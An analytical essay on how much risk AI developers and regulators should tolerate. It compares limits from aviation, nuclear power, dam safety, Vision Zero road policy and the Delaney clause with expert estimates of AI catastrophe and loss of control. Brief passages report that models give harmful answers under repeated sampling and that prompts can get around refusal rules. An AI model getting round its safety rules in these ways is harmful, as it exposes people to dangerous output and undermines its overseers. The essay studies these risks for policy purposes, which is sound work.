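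The number came from accident records. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of them. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), it seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of the total:

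1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight-hours without a given failure to show from flight data alone that its rate is within the limit, so it has to use a model instead. Suppose an aircraft has two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if 1 in 1,000 of each system's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a fire, the aircraft loses both about once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit.

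The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) combines its probability limit with other requirements. In its guidance, FAA (1988) told designers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the aircraft could still land. The current version, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also describes an exception for emergency evacuation equipment. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead of a probability calculation, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out its probability. An AI regulator could copy both ideas by requiring developers to show that no single failed safeguard would lead to a catastrophe, even if nobody can calculate how likely the failure is.

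### Reactors and their neighbours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to risks that people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal allows 1 in 2 million. A second goal applies the same 0.1% limit to cancer deaths. The NRC notes that this policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced later rules.

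For day-to-day use, regulators turn goals like these into limits on what happens inside the plant. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show a probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of limits from many industries, puts the American limit for a large release ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000, so summaries of even long-established limits can differ.

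Britain's bands attach numbers to HSE's distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a nuclear plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the duty to keep reducing the risk applies until further reduction would be disproportionately expensive. This duty can be stricter than comparing costs with the value of a statistical life, because it can require a safeguard that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth. Behrens and Özcan consider the duty more important in Britain than the numbers.

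### Lower limits for larger disasters

A limit on the risk to each person doesn't depend on how many people would die together. Some regulators of dams and flood defences therefore draw a curve that lowers the maximum permitted probability as the death toll rises. On the simplest curve, the limit is ten times lower for ten times as many deaths, so the expected number of deaths per year at the limit stays the same. A steeper curve gives extra weight to large disasters. The table shows one curve of each kind, both starting from an invented limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a disaster that kills 10 people.

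| Deaths | Proportional curve, per year | Steeper curve, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6 billion trillion |

Nobody designed these curves for human extinction, and the bottom row extrapolates them a long way. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, derived a similarly tiny number from policy on radiation hazards. Kent calculated that to be consistent with that policy, the risk of a global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ (a million billion) a year, even ignoring the lives of future generations.

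Kent was responding to a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". With 6 billion people alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. A second group based its argument on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of natural collisions, and its most cautious bound allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

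Kent stresses that these are bounds, not estimates. The true risk could have been zero, and most physicists found the theoretical arguments against the danger convincing. But the first group wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time, their bound is compatible with a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

An even looser precedent comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the figure up. Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to help set the acceptable risk before anyone proposes it.

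### Numbers for AI

The best-known proposal for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argues that the acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes today's AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That implies a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. According to the columnist Koch, Russell would require developers to prove before deployment that the risk of losing control is below the limit.

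Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage, but the conclusion is lenient compared with the dam curves. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction means 80 expected deaths a year, while the proportional curve in the table allows one expected death every thousand years. Kent's limit is ten million times lower than the looser end of Russell's range.

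Other published numbers mainly illustrate what a limit could look like. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Nuclear regulators would find such numbers very high.

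### From a tolerance to a safeguard

An engineer can't tell from a limit like "1% a year" alone whether a model needs another filter. Campos and colleagues connect the limit to such decisions with two measurements. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. Once the developer has set its tolerance and measured the model's score, it can use a risk model of the pathways to harm to work out how effective the safeguard must be.

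In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a certain level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They don't calculate the link, but an invented version with the same tolerance shows how it could work. Suppose that 50 criminal groups a year try to use the model for a major attack, and that 1 successful attack in 50 causes more than $500 million in damage. Experts also estimate how often a group with the model's full help would succeed where it would otherwise have failed. The expected number of disasters a year is:

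50 groups × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success × 1/50

To stay within the tolerance, this must be at most 0.01.

| Score on the test | Chance of success with full help | Disasters per year without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | None |
| 60% | 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 95% |

If the developer's best safeguards stop 90% of groups, it can release the model that scores 60% but not the one that scores 80%. In the second case, Campos and colleagues would want it to pause development until its safeguards are good enough. The developer can estimate most of these numbers before training the model.

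The calculation could easily be wrong. If 1 successful attack in 5 caused a disaster, instead of 1 in 50, the safeguards for the 60% model would have to stop 98% of groups. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risk is still difficult. But a developer that simply announces "strong safeguards above 60%" has made the same assumptions without writing them down. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about an earlier version of the framework, describes a typical argument over whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person objects that a model could lead to more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, finds that acceptable. Their disagreement about safeguards was partly a disagreement about how much risk to accept.

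### How far the estimates exceed the limits

Most published estimates of extinction risk are far above Russell's limit. The table compares several with the looser end of Russell's range, 1 in 100 million a year. Where an estimate has no time frame, the comparison spreads the risk over a century.

| Estimate | Total risk | Average per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on Metaculus: AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | 1 in 2,500 | 40,000 |
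| AI researchers in 2023, median: extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic: catastrophic harm to humanity | 25% | 1 in 400 | 250,000 |
| Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic | Below 0.01% | Below 1 in a million | Up to 100 |

The figures for Metaculus and LeCun come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and the researchers' median comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The researchers' mean was 16.2%, much higher than their median. Some of their colleagues distrust the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because many questions seemed to assume that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

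For smaller catastrophes, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause one within five years. The experts answered anonymously and could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts expect at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe from each of 18 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. This is equivalent to about 4.7% a year, which is 47,000 times the American limit that Behrens and Özcan give for large radioactive releases. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put all 24 risks above 5%.

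These figures are less alarming than they look because the study also counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. At $14.2 million per statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, far fewer than the million deaths in the same category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equivalent, and describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

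### What the public would accept

In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares this standard with forecasts of AI catastrophe, which imply at least 4,000 times as much risk as aviation. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 expected deaths a year, or five full airliners a day. Noetel also helped to run the survey of 272 experts and favours stricter regulation.

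Half of the survey's respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

These answers are hard to turn into a single limit. If half the respondents would refuse a 1% risk, the other half may be willing to take it for a large enough benefit, and 1% is far riskier than a flight. People may want aviation-level safety when AI's benefits aren't mentioned, but accept more risk when they are. Someone who supports a delay that reduces the risk to 0.5% also may not find 0.5% acceptable. The survey is good evidence that most Australians would trade years of progress for safety, but weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept.

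### When experts can't agree on the probability

The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it practically zero. When experts disagree this much, a sceptic can reasonably ask which estimate anyone would compare with a limit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to study the arguments.

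One reply is that we don't need a precise estimate to tell that the risk exceeds a limit by a factor of 40,000, and that the coarse bands Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would be enough. But this would convince only people who accept that the risk is substantial. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a trillion would conclude that AI already meets Russell's limit.

A better reply is to require the developer to show that the risk is below the limit, as Russell proposes. If the evidence is compatible with any risk from zero to 10%, the developer has not shown that the risk is below one in 100 million. But a developer might never be able to meet this requirement. Suppose it has a careful argument that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake is then a million times larger than the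 probability the argument was meant to establish. A strict limit could also lead developers to produce the "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments" that *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns about.

The nuclear industry had similar difficulties at first. At a meeting the OECD reported on, some experts thought AI was too new and too general for limits like aviation's. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that the engineer Chauncey Starr developed early methods of nuclear risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, early nuclear estimates were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and led to better ones.

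Similar progress may be possible for some AI risks. Caputo and colleagues expect small AI-enabled cyberattacks to come before large ones, because weak systems are easier to break into. Each small attack gives analysts data on one step of the pathway to a disaster. Loss of control may come without such warnings, and Caputo and colleagues would use written scenarios for risks whose estimates have error bars that are too large. For these risks, a rule like the FAA's on single failures would probably be more useful than a number.

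### A loss with no upper bound

Calculating an expected loss requires a figure for the size of the loss as well as its probability. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation, and nobody can say how many people that would be. If the loss is unlimited, even a one in a trillion chance of extinction makes the expected loss unlimited. Developers would then have to avoid building AI because it might cause extinction, but also have to build it because it might prevent extinction from something else.

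A regulator can avoid this by counting only the people alive now. This gives the most lenient limit that concern for human lives would support before considering AI's benefits, because anyone who also cares about future generations should want a lower one. The benefits could justify accepting more risk, and Jones calculates that cures for diseases might justify much more. Developers who rely on this argument should have to make it openly. Campos and colleagues would let them depart from the norms of other industries only with a documented justification, such as a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

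### People who never agreed to the risk

Russell warned that technology companies are gambling with the future of the human species (Fortune, 2026). Even people who have never used AI could die in an engineered pandemic.

Unanimous consent to the risks of AI is impossible, as it is for nuclear power. Regulators deal with this problem partly by giving the public more protection than workers. For each rocket launch, American rules allow a risk of death or serious injury of 1 in 100,000 to the most exposed worker but only 1 in a million to the most exposed member of the public. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance for AI through a democratically legitimate process, as the FAA does for aviation. This would give some say only to citizens of the country that holds the process. A Kenyan farmer has no vote on how much risk an American agency lets an American company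 impose on the world. National regulation of reactors has the same gap, since radiation crosses borders, but most victims of a reactor accident would probably live nearby.

### Many developers, one world

If 20 companies each stay below a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% per year

Each company could truthfully report that it had kept its promise. As Caputo and colleagues put it, "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively", but most discussion of risk management concerns one company at a time.

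The designers of aviation's limit avoided this by starting with the total risk they would accept and dividing it among 100 failure conditions. Similarly, a regulator that wanted to keep the total for AI below 1% a year could give each of 20 companies a limit of about 0.05%. Campos and colleagues apply the same idea within a single company, which can divide its "budget" of risk among capabilities.

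Dividing the total risk among companies is harder because their number changes. If it grows from 20 to 40, the regulator must halve each company's limit or let the total double. Nuclear limits have this weakness too. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year allows an average of one core-damage accident a century in a fleet of 100 reactors, and one a decade in a fleet of 1,000.

AI companies make the problem worse when they judge their models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds over some baseline, because this can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations increasingly do this, and do so inconsistently. A regulator could add up the risks only if companies estimated them against the same baseline.

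Even then, the total would leave out some developers. A commenter on *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that open-source models may soon be more dangerous than any responsible company's models, since anyone can download and modify them. Even if every large company kept its promise, a developer that had made no promise could still release the same capabilities to the public a few years later.

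## Promises of zero harm

A developer could try to avoid the question of tolerable rates by promising that its product will harm nobody. Governments and companies often promise "zero", but they can mean any of four things by it.

| Meaning of "zero" | Example | What one death would show |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | "Our chatbot will not seriously harm anyone." | The claim was false |
| An aspiration | "We are working towards a chatbot that harms nobody." | The work is unfinished |
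| A target with a date | "Our goal is no serious harm from 2030 onwards." | The developer missed its target, if the death came after 2029 |
| A refusal to call any harm acceptable | "We will never regard a serious harm as acceptable." | Nothing by itself |

Someone can refuse to accept any harm and still expect some. A police chief who considers every killing unacceptable will still budget for murder investigations next year. The budget is based on a forecast, and the refusal concerns how the police should respond to each killing. Similarly, a developer could forecast serious harms and set a ceiling on them without calling any of them acceptable. That is close to what the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) means by a "tolerable" risk. The developer would contradict itself only if it stopped looking for ways to reduce harm once below the ceiling.

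### Sweden's Vision Zero

The best-known promise of zero harm is Sweden's long-term goal of zero road deaths. In 1995, five young people died near Stockholm when their car slid into the concrete base of a lamp post. *How dreams can become reality* (Lindberg, 2017) recounts that the regional road director planned to install an identical base because the authorities held the driver responsible for the crash. The plan shocked Claes Tingvall, the road administration's new head of traffic safety. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall recalls answering "Zero!" when the minister responsible for transport asked how many deaths Sweden should aim for in the long term.

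The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road safety policy, in October 1997. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) base the policy on the ethical principle that deaths and serious injuries on the roads can never be acceptable. They write that zero "is not a target to be achieved by a certain date" and assume that crashes will continue. The policy is therefore an aspiration and a refusal to accept serious harm, without a prediction that such harm will end.

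The policy made the people who design roads and vehicles ultimately responsible for safety. If drivers break the rules and someone is badly hurt, the designers have to take further steps. Designers start from the force a human body can survive, which leads to a maximum speed for each kind of road:

- 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians
- 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side
- 70 km/h where they can collide head-on
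- 100 km/h or more where none of these is possible.

Under this approach, a safe junction can have more crashes than a dangerous one, as long as nobody is seriously hurt in its crashes. Roundabouts, for example, tend to cause more collisions than traffic lights but fewer deaths.

Sweden's most distinctive change was the "2+1" road, which has three lanes, with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and the middle lane alternating between them. Tingvall wanted to try it on a stretch of road where 21 people had died in eight years. Only 0.3% of Swedes polled thought 2+1 roads sounded like a good idea, and at the opening in 1998 journalists asked what would happen when "the bloodbath ensued". A woman who later hit the barrier sent the road administration a card saying that she would have died without it. According to Lindberg, a 2+1 road costs 2,000 to 5,000 kronor per metre and a motorway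 20,000 to 90,000, so Sweden could protect far more road for the same money. It has built about 4,000 km, which by one estimate saves around 100 lives a year. The estimate may be generous, because Lindberg's book comes from ÅF, an engineering consultancy that promotes Vision Zero.

### The record of deaths

Swedish road deaths have fallen by about 85% from their peak in the 1960s, but much of that fall came before Vision Zero. The table combines figures from the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) and Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official Swedish statistics.

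| Year | Road deaths | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,313 | |
| 1990 | 772 | −2.2% |
| 2000 | 591 | −2.6% |
| 2010 | 266 | −7.7% |
| 2020 | 204 | −2.6% |
| 2025 | 203 | −0.1% |

Road deaths in Sweden fell about three times as fast in the 2000s as in the decades before. Part of the difference is due to the exclusion of suicides from the figures since 2010, but adding 30 suicides to the 2010 figure would still leave a fall of nearly 7% a year. Cars also became safer in this period, in Sweden and elsewhere, so the policy can't explain the whole fall.

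Progress has since slowed. Sweden had fewer road deaths in 2025 than in any year since the Second World War, but only one fewer than in 2020. It still had the lowest road death rate in the EU in 2025, at 20 per million people, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

Sweden refuses to accept any road death, but it also publishes interim targets for the number of deaths. It met its target of at most 220 in 2020 and has set another of 133 for 2030. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* shows that deaths in 2024 were above the path to the 2030 target. To get from 203 deaths to 133 in five years, Sweden would have to reduce deaths by about 8% a year, slightly faster than in its best decade.

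Sweden, like the US Department of Transportation, uses people's willingness to pay for safety to estimate the cost of crashes. This is hard to reconcile with one of the ethical rules that Tingvall and Haworth quote, that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits". Swedish motorways have limits of 110 or 120 km/h, and in 2020 only about half of the traffic on state roads kept to the limit. Lower speeds with stricter enforcement would save lives, so Sweden is trading some safety for mobility.

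### Can an unreachable goal be rational?

Critics of Vision Zero most often call it irrational (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, *Vision Zero*, 2007). Managers often learn that goals should be attainable, because people give up on a goal they cannot reach. An impossible goal also seems useless for choosing between options, since none of them will achieve it.

Rosencrantz and colleagues reply that a goal only has to be approachable. Nobody expects to achieve perfect equality or abolish murder, but governments can get closer to both and can tell which policies help. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) likewise offers a "cautious defense" of such goals. Psychologists have also found that harder goals usually lead people to try harder, until the goal seems hopeless. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik compared counties in the 1980s and found that those with highly ambitious numerical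 targets improved their road safety most. But the counties had chosen their own targets, and those that cared most about safety may have chosen the most ambitious ones.

A deadline makes an unreachable goal much harder to defend. New York City adopted its own Vision Zero in 2014 and aimed to end traffic deaths by 2024, but about 250 people died on its streets that year. Volvo wanted nobody to be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020. In 2019 the company acknowledged that technology alone would not achieve this, partly because of speeding and drunk drivers. Sweden avoided this kind of failure by setting no deadline for reaching zero and setting deadlines only for targets it had some chance of meeting.

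Even if Vision Zero is a rational goal, Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, questions whether it is morally superior to other approaches, since someone who wants as few deaths as possible may do exactly the same things as someone who wants none. Elvik's worry was more practical: money spent on road safety could save more lives elsewhere. If the next road barrier would cost $50 million per death prevented and a hospital programme would cost $5 million, a government that put roads first would save one person for every ten it could have saved.

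Defenders of Vision Zero reply that they accept compromises but regard them as temporary. A planner who considers 200 deaths a failure has a reason to look for ways to prevent them, which a planner who considers them optimal lacks. This is an advantage, but the planner still has to decide which barrier to build this year and which to leave for later. Refusing to accept deaths doesn't settle that, and Sweden uses numbers other than zero to decide.

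### "Zero harm" at work

Many construction and mining companies have "zero harm" programmes for their workers. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) support the idea in *Vision Zero* and describe it as "a process - rather than a target". But a manager who earns a bonus for an accident-free month still has a target, and can reach it by preventing accidents or by keeping them out of the records.

Under-reporting is common in construction, with or without zero-harm programmes. In 2008 the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury logs of 38 American construction contractors with insurance claims from the same workers. Companies with a good safety climate left 47% of injuries out of their logs, and those with a poor one left out 81%. The study shows that a low injury count can be unreliable, but it did not test zero-harm policies, so it only suggests how pressure to reach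 zero might affect the count.

Deaths are much harder to hide. *UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared fatal and major accidents at large British contractors with and without zero policies. Workers at companies with such policies appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. Sherratt and Dainty called this a possible "zero paradox" but advised caution about the result.

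The caution is justified, because large contractors have few deaths in any one year. If two equally safe groups of companies employed the same number of people and had ten deaths between them, chance alone would produce a split of 6 to 4 or wider about three-quarters of the time. Companies with zero policies may also take on more dangerous projects. According to a critique published by Neucom, the comparison also sorted companies by their use of "zero" without establishing how managers applied the policy on site. The study gives reason to doubt that the slogan saves lives, but doesn't show that it causes deaths.

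A target of zero harm could plausibly do harm in two ways. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) notes that zero targets may inspire some workers and alienate others who consider them unattainable. They may also direct attention to the wrong accidents. John Green, the safety head of the contractor Laing O'Rourke, told Construction Manager that the model rests on a logical fallacy, because research had not found that eliminating minor accidents prevents deaths. A site can get close to zero accidents by preventing common minor injuries, such as cut fingers, while its cranes remain as dangerous as before.

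If an AI company told its staff to reach zero serious incidents, they could reclassify a suicide as unrelated to the chatbot, or spend their time on rude answers because these are easier to count.

### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause, added to US food law in 1958, forbids regulators to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It makes no exception for tiny doses or for benefits that outweigh the risk.

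This rule was workable while chemists could detect only fairly large traces and had tested few substances for cancer. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion instead of parts per million, so an unchanged food that had passed in 1958 could fail thirty years later. When tests on rats linked saccharin to cancer in 1977, the FDA proposed a ban, but Congress kept the sweetener on sale with a warning label.

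In the 1980s the FDA tried to exempt two cosmetic dyes that came under a similar clause for colourings. It estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, gave users a lifetime chance of cancer of at most 1 in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans had used it, the expected number of cancers would have been at most about one-eightieth. A federal court agreed that the risk was trivial but ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception.

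With pesticides, the clause may even have made food more dangerous. It applied to residues that became concentrated when manufacturers processed a crop. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed out in 1987 that the rule could block a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while leaving an older, more dangerous one on the market. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to allow negligible risks, but another federal court stopped it in 1992.

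In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. The new standard for them is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which still sounds like zero to the public. But for pesticides that may cause cancer at any dose, regulators have generally treated a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million as low enough, a figure found in the technical documents. If all 340 million Americans faced that risk, about 340 of them would get cancer as a result.

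The original clause still covers food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food, because the dye caused cancer in male rats. The agency did so even though it said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

A promise that a chatbot will never produce a dangerous answer would run into the same trouble as the Delaney clause. In tests by Angell and colleagues, a model gave harmful answers to far more of the requests when it answered each one thousands of times instead of once. A developer that had promised no dangerous answers would look worse the more it tested, so it would have a reason to test less.

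### The premium for exactly zero

Companies have a commercial reason to imply zero risk, because people will pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it. In a 1987 study, Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber asked American shoppers how much extra they would pay for safer household products. One product was an insecticide that caused two kinds of poisoning, each at a rate of 15 cases per 10,000 bottles. Parents of young children said they would pay about $2.40 more per bottle to reduce both risks to 5 in 10,000, and about $8.10 more to reduce them to zero.

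The first ten cases were therefore worth about 24 cents each and the last five about $1.14 each, nearly five times as much. The shoppers were answering a survey and did not have to spend the money, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

Some of this premium is reasonable. A parent can stop worrying about a bottle and leave it in an unlocked cupboard if they know it is harmless, but not if it is merely safer. But the preference for zero can also lead to more deaths. In 1993 Jonathan Baron and colleagues asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four. Two of the plans each prevented six cancers across both sites. Another prevented only five but made one site completely safe, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the better plans.

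The premium customers place on zero risk penalises honest companies. If one chatbot developer publishes a rate of one serious harm per 10 million user-weeks and its rival calls its product "safe", some customers will assume the rival's rate is zero and choose its product even if it is more dangerous.

### When "safe" misleads

Someone who calls a bridge "safe" means that the risk of crossing it is too small to worry about, and listeners understand this, so the word doesn't mislead them. It does mislead when it leads people to underestimate a risk and they would act differently if they knew the actual risk. This is more likely with a chatbot than with a car, whose dangers are well known.

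AI companies' safety statements vary in how much they imply. "We want to build safe AI" is an aspiration, and a death caused by the company's product would not make it false. "Safety is our top priority" is a claim about the company's conduct, which its internal emails could disprove. "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers" is a claim about the product. If the developer knows of ten serious harms a week among teenage users, parents who rely on it will probably misjudge the danger. The developer could correct them by publishing the measured rate alongside the claim, even without committing to a maximum acceptable rate.

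American consumer-protection law draws similar distinctions. The Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it presumes that safety matters to them. A company can also deceive people by leaving out a fact they need. It must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. Vague boasts that nobody would take literally are usually legal. EU law is similar, and under it a commercial statement can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct.

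Claims without a number can break these rules. In 2016 Uber agreed to pay at least $10 million to settle a lawsuit in which the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles accused it of misleading riders about safety. Uber had advertised its background checks on drivers as industry-leading, but they did not include the fingerprinting required of taxi drivers. The prosecutors could compare Uber's checks with those for taxis. It would be much harder to prove that a general chatbot is not "safe", because there is no agreed rate of harm below which a chatbot counts as safe.

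The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague claims of safety rather than publish an error rate. Texas investigated Pieces over an error rate it had advertised, and the company could have avoided the investigation by calling its summaries "safe and accurate" without giving a number. Regulators could weaken this incentive by asking any developer that advertises a product as safe to show what rate of harm it had in mind and what evidence it had when it made the claim.

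### Absolute rules for a model

A developer can give a model an absolute rule about its conduct without promising zero harm. Claude's constitution, for example, forbids the model to help anyone trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties, however good the reasons they offer. Many hospitals likewise require surgical teams to always count their sponges before closing a patient. Surgeons still occasionally leave a sponge inside someone, but that doesn't mean the hospital lied about its rule.

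An absolute rule can make sense even if risks should normally be weighed against benefits. A model that assessed each request for help with a nerve agent on its merits would sometimes get one wrong, and people with bad intentions would learn which stories work. Refusing every such request will occasionally frustrate a legitimate researcher, but that does far less harm than one successful attack.

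A developer can absolutely forbid its model to help build weapons and still publish an estimate of how often the model will break that rule. The rule is a requirement, while a promise that the model never breaks it is a factual claim, which testers can refute by finding a prompt that gets around the rule. Even if the model always obeyed the rule, people could still be harmed, because an attacker could build a weapon using answers that each seemed harmless, or use another company's model.

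## The argument that a stated rate improves accountability

The main practical argument for publishing a ceiling on harm is that outsiders could then hold the developer to it. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer that releases a product already accepts some rate of harm.
2. If it states that rate, the people at risk can object to it.
3. If it states the rate before seeing the results, it can't decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.
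4. If the measured rate goes above the stated one, everyone can see that the developer has to act.
5. With a common limit, the developer can spend its safety effort where it prevents the most harm.

Koessler and colleagues make several of these points in favour of risk thresholds, though they doubt that a threshold should settle any decision by itself.

### Tolerances that leaked

Some technology companies have written down how much harm they will tolerate, but the public learned of it only through leaks and lawsuits. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If the software estimated a 90% chance for each of 1,000 advertisers,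 Meta would ban none of them, although about 900 would be frauds. According to Reuters, Meta also told the team that vetted advertisers not to take any action that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture, that the 10% estimate was too broad and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. Two US senators called for an investigation. Meta also tolerated more serious harm than most scams cause, according to testimony in a lawsuit against social media companies. Instagram's former head of safety and well-being said that when she joined Meta in 2020, it suspended accounts for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation. Meta has said that it now immediately removes accounts involved in trafficking.

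These cases support the claim that people can object to a tolerance once they know about it, but give less support to the claim that companies already have a harm rate in mind. Meta's numbers were a level of certainty, a share of revenue and a count of violations. Each implies some amount of harm, but perhaps nobody at Meta had worked out how much. A chatbot developer might likewise have dozens of rules for its model without knowing what rate of harm they allow. It would have to find out before it could publish a ceiling, which is a reason to ask for one.

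A published number also makes objections more specific. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. If a developer published a single ceiling for all of a chatbot's users, parents could ask for a stricter one for teenagers. But if the developer is free to ignore them, the number gives them only grounds for complaint.

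### Fixing the limit in advance

A limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk. The Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' own industry body, agrees. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions may become "more ad hoc". But Koessler and colleagues point out that a fixed limit also gives a company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, since it can't change the limit instead.

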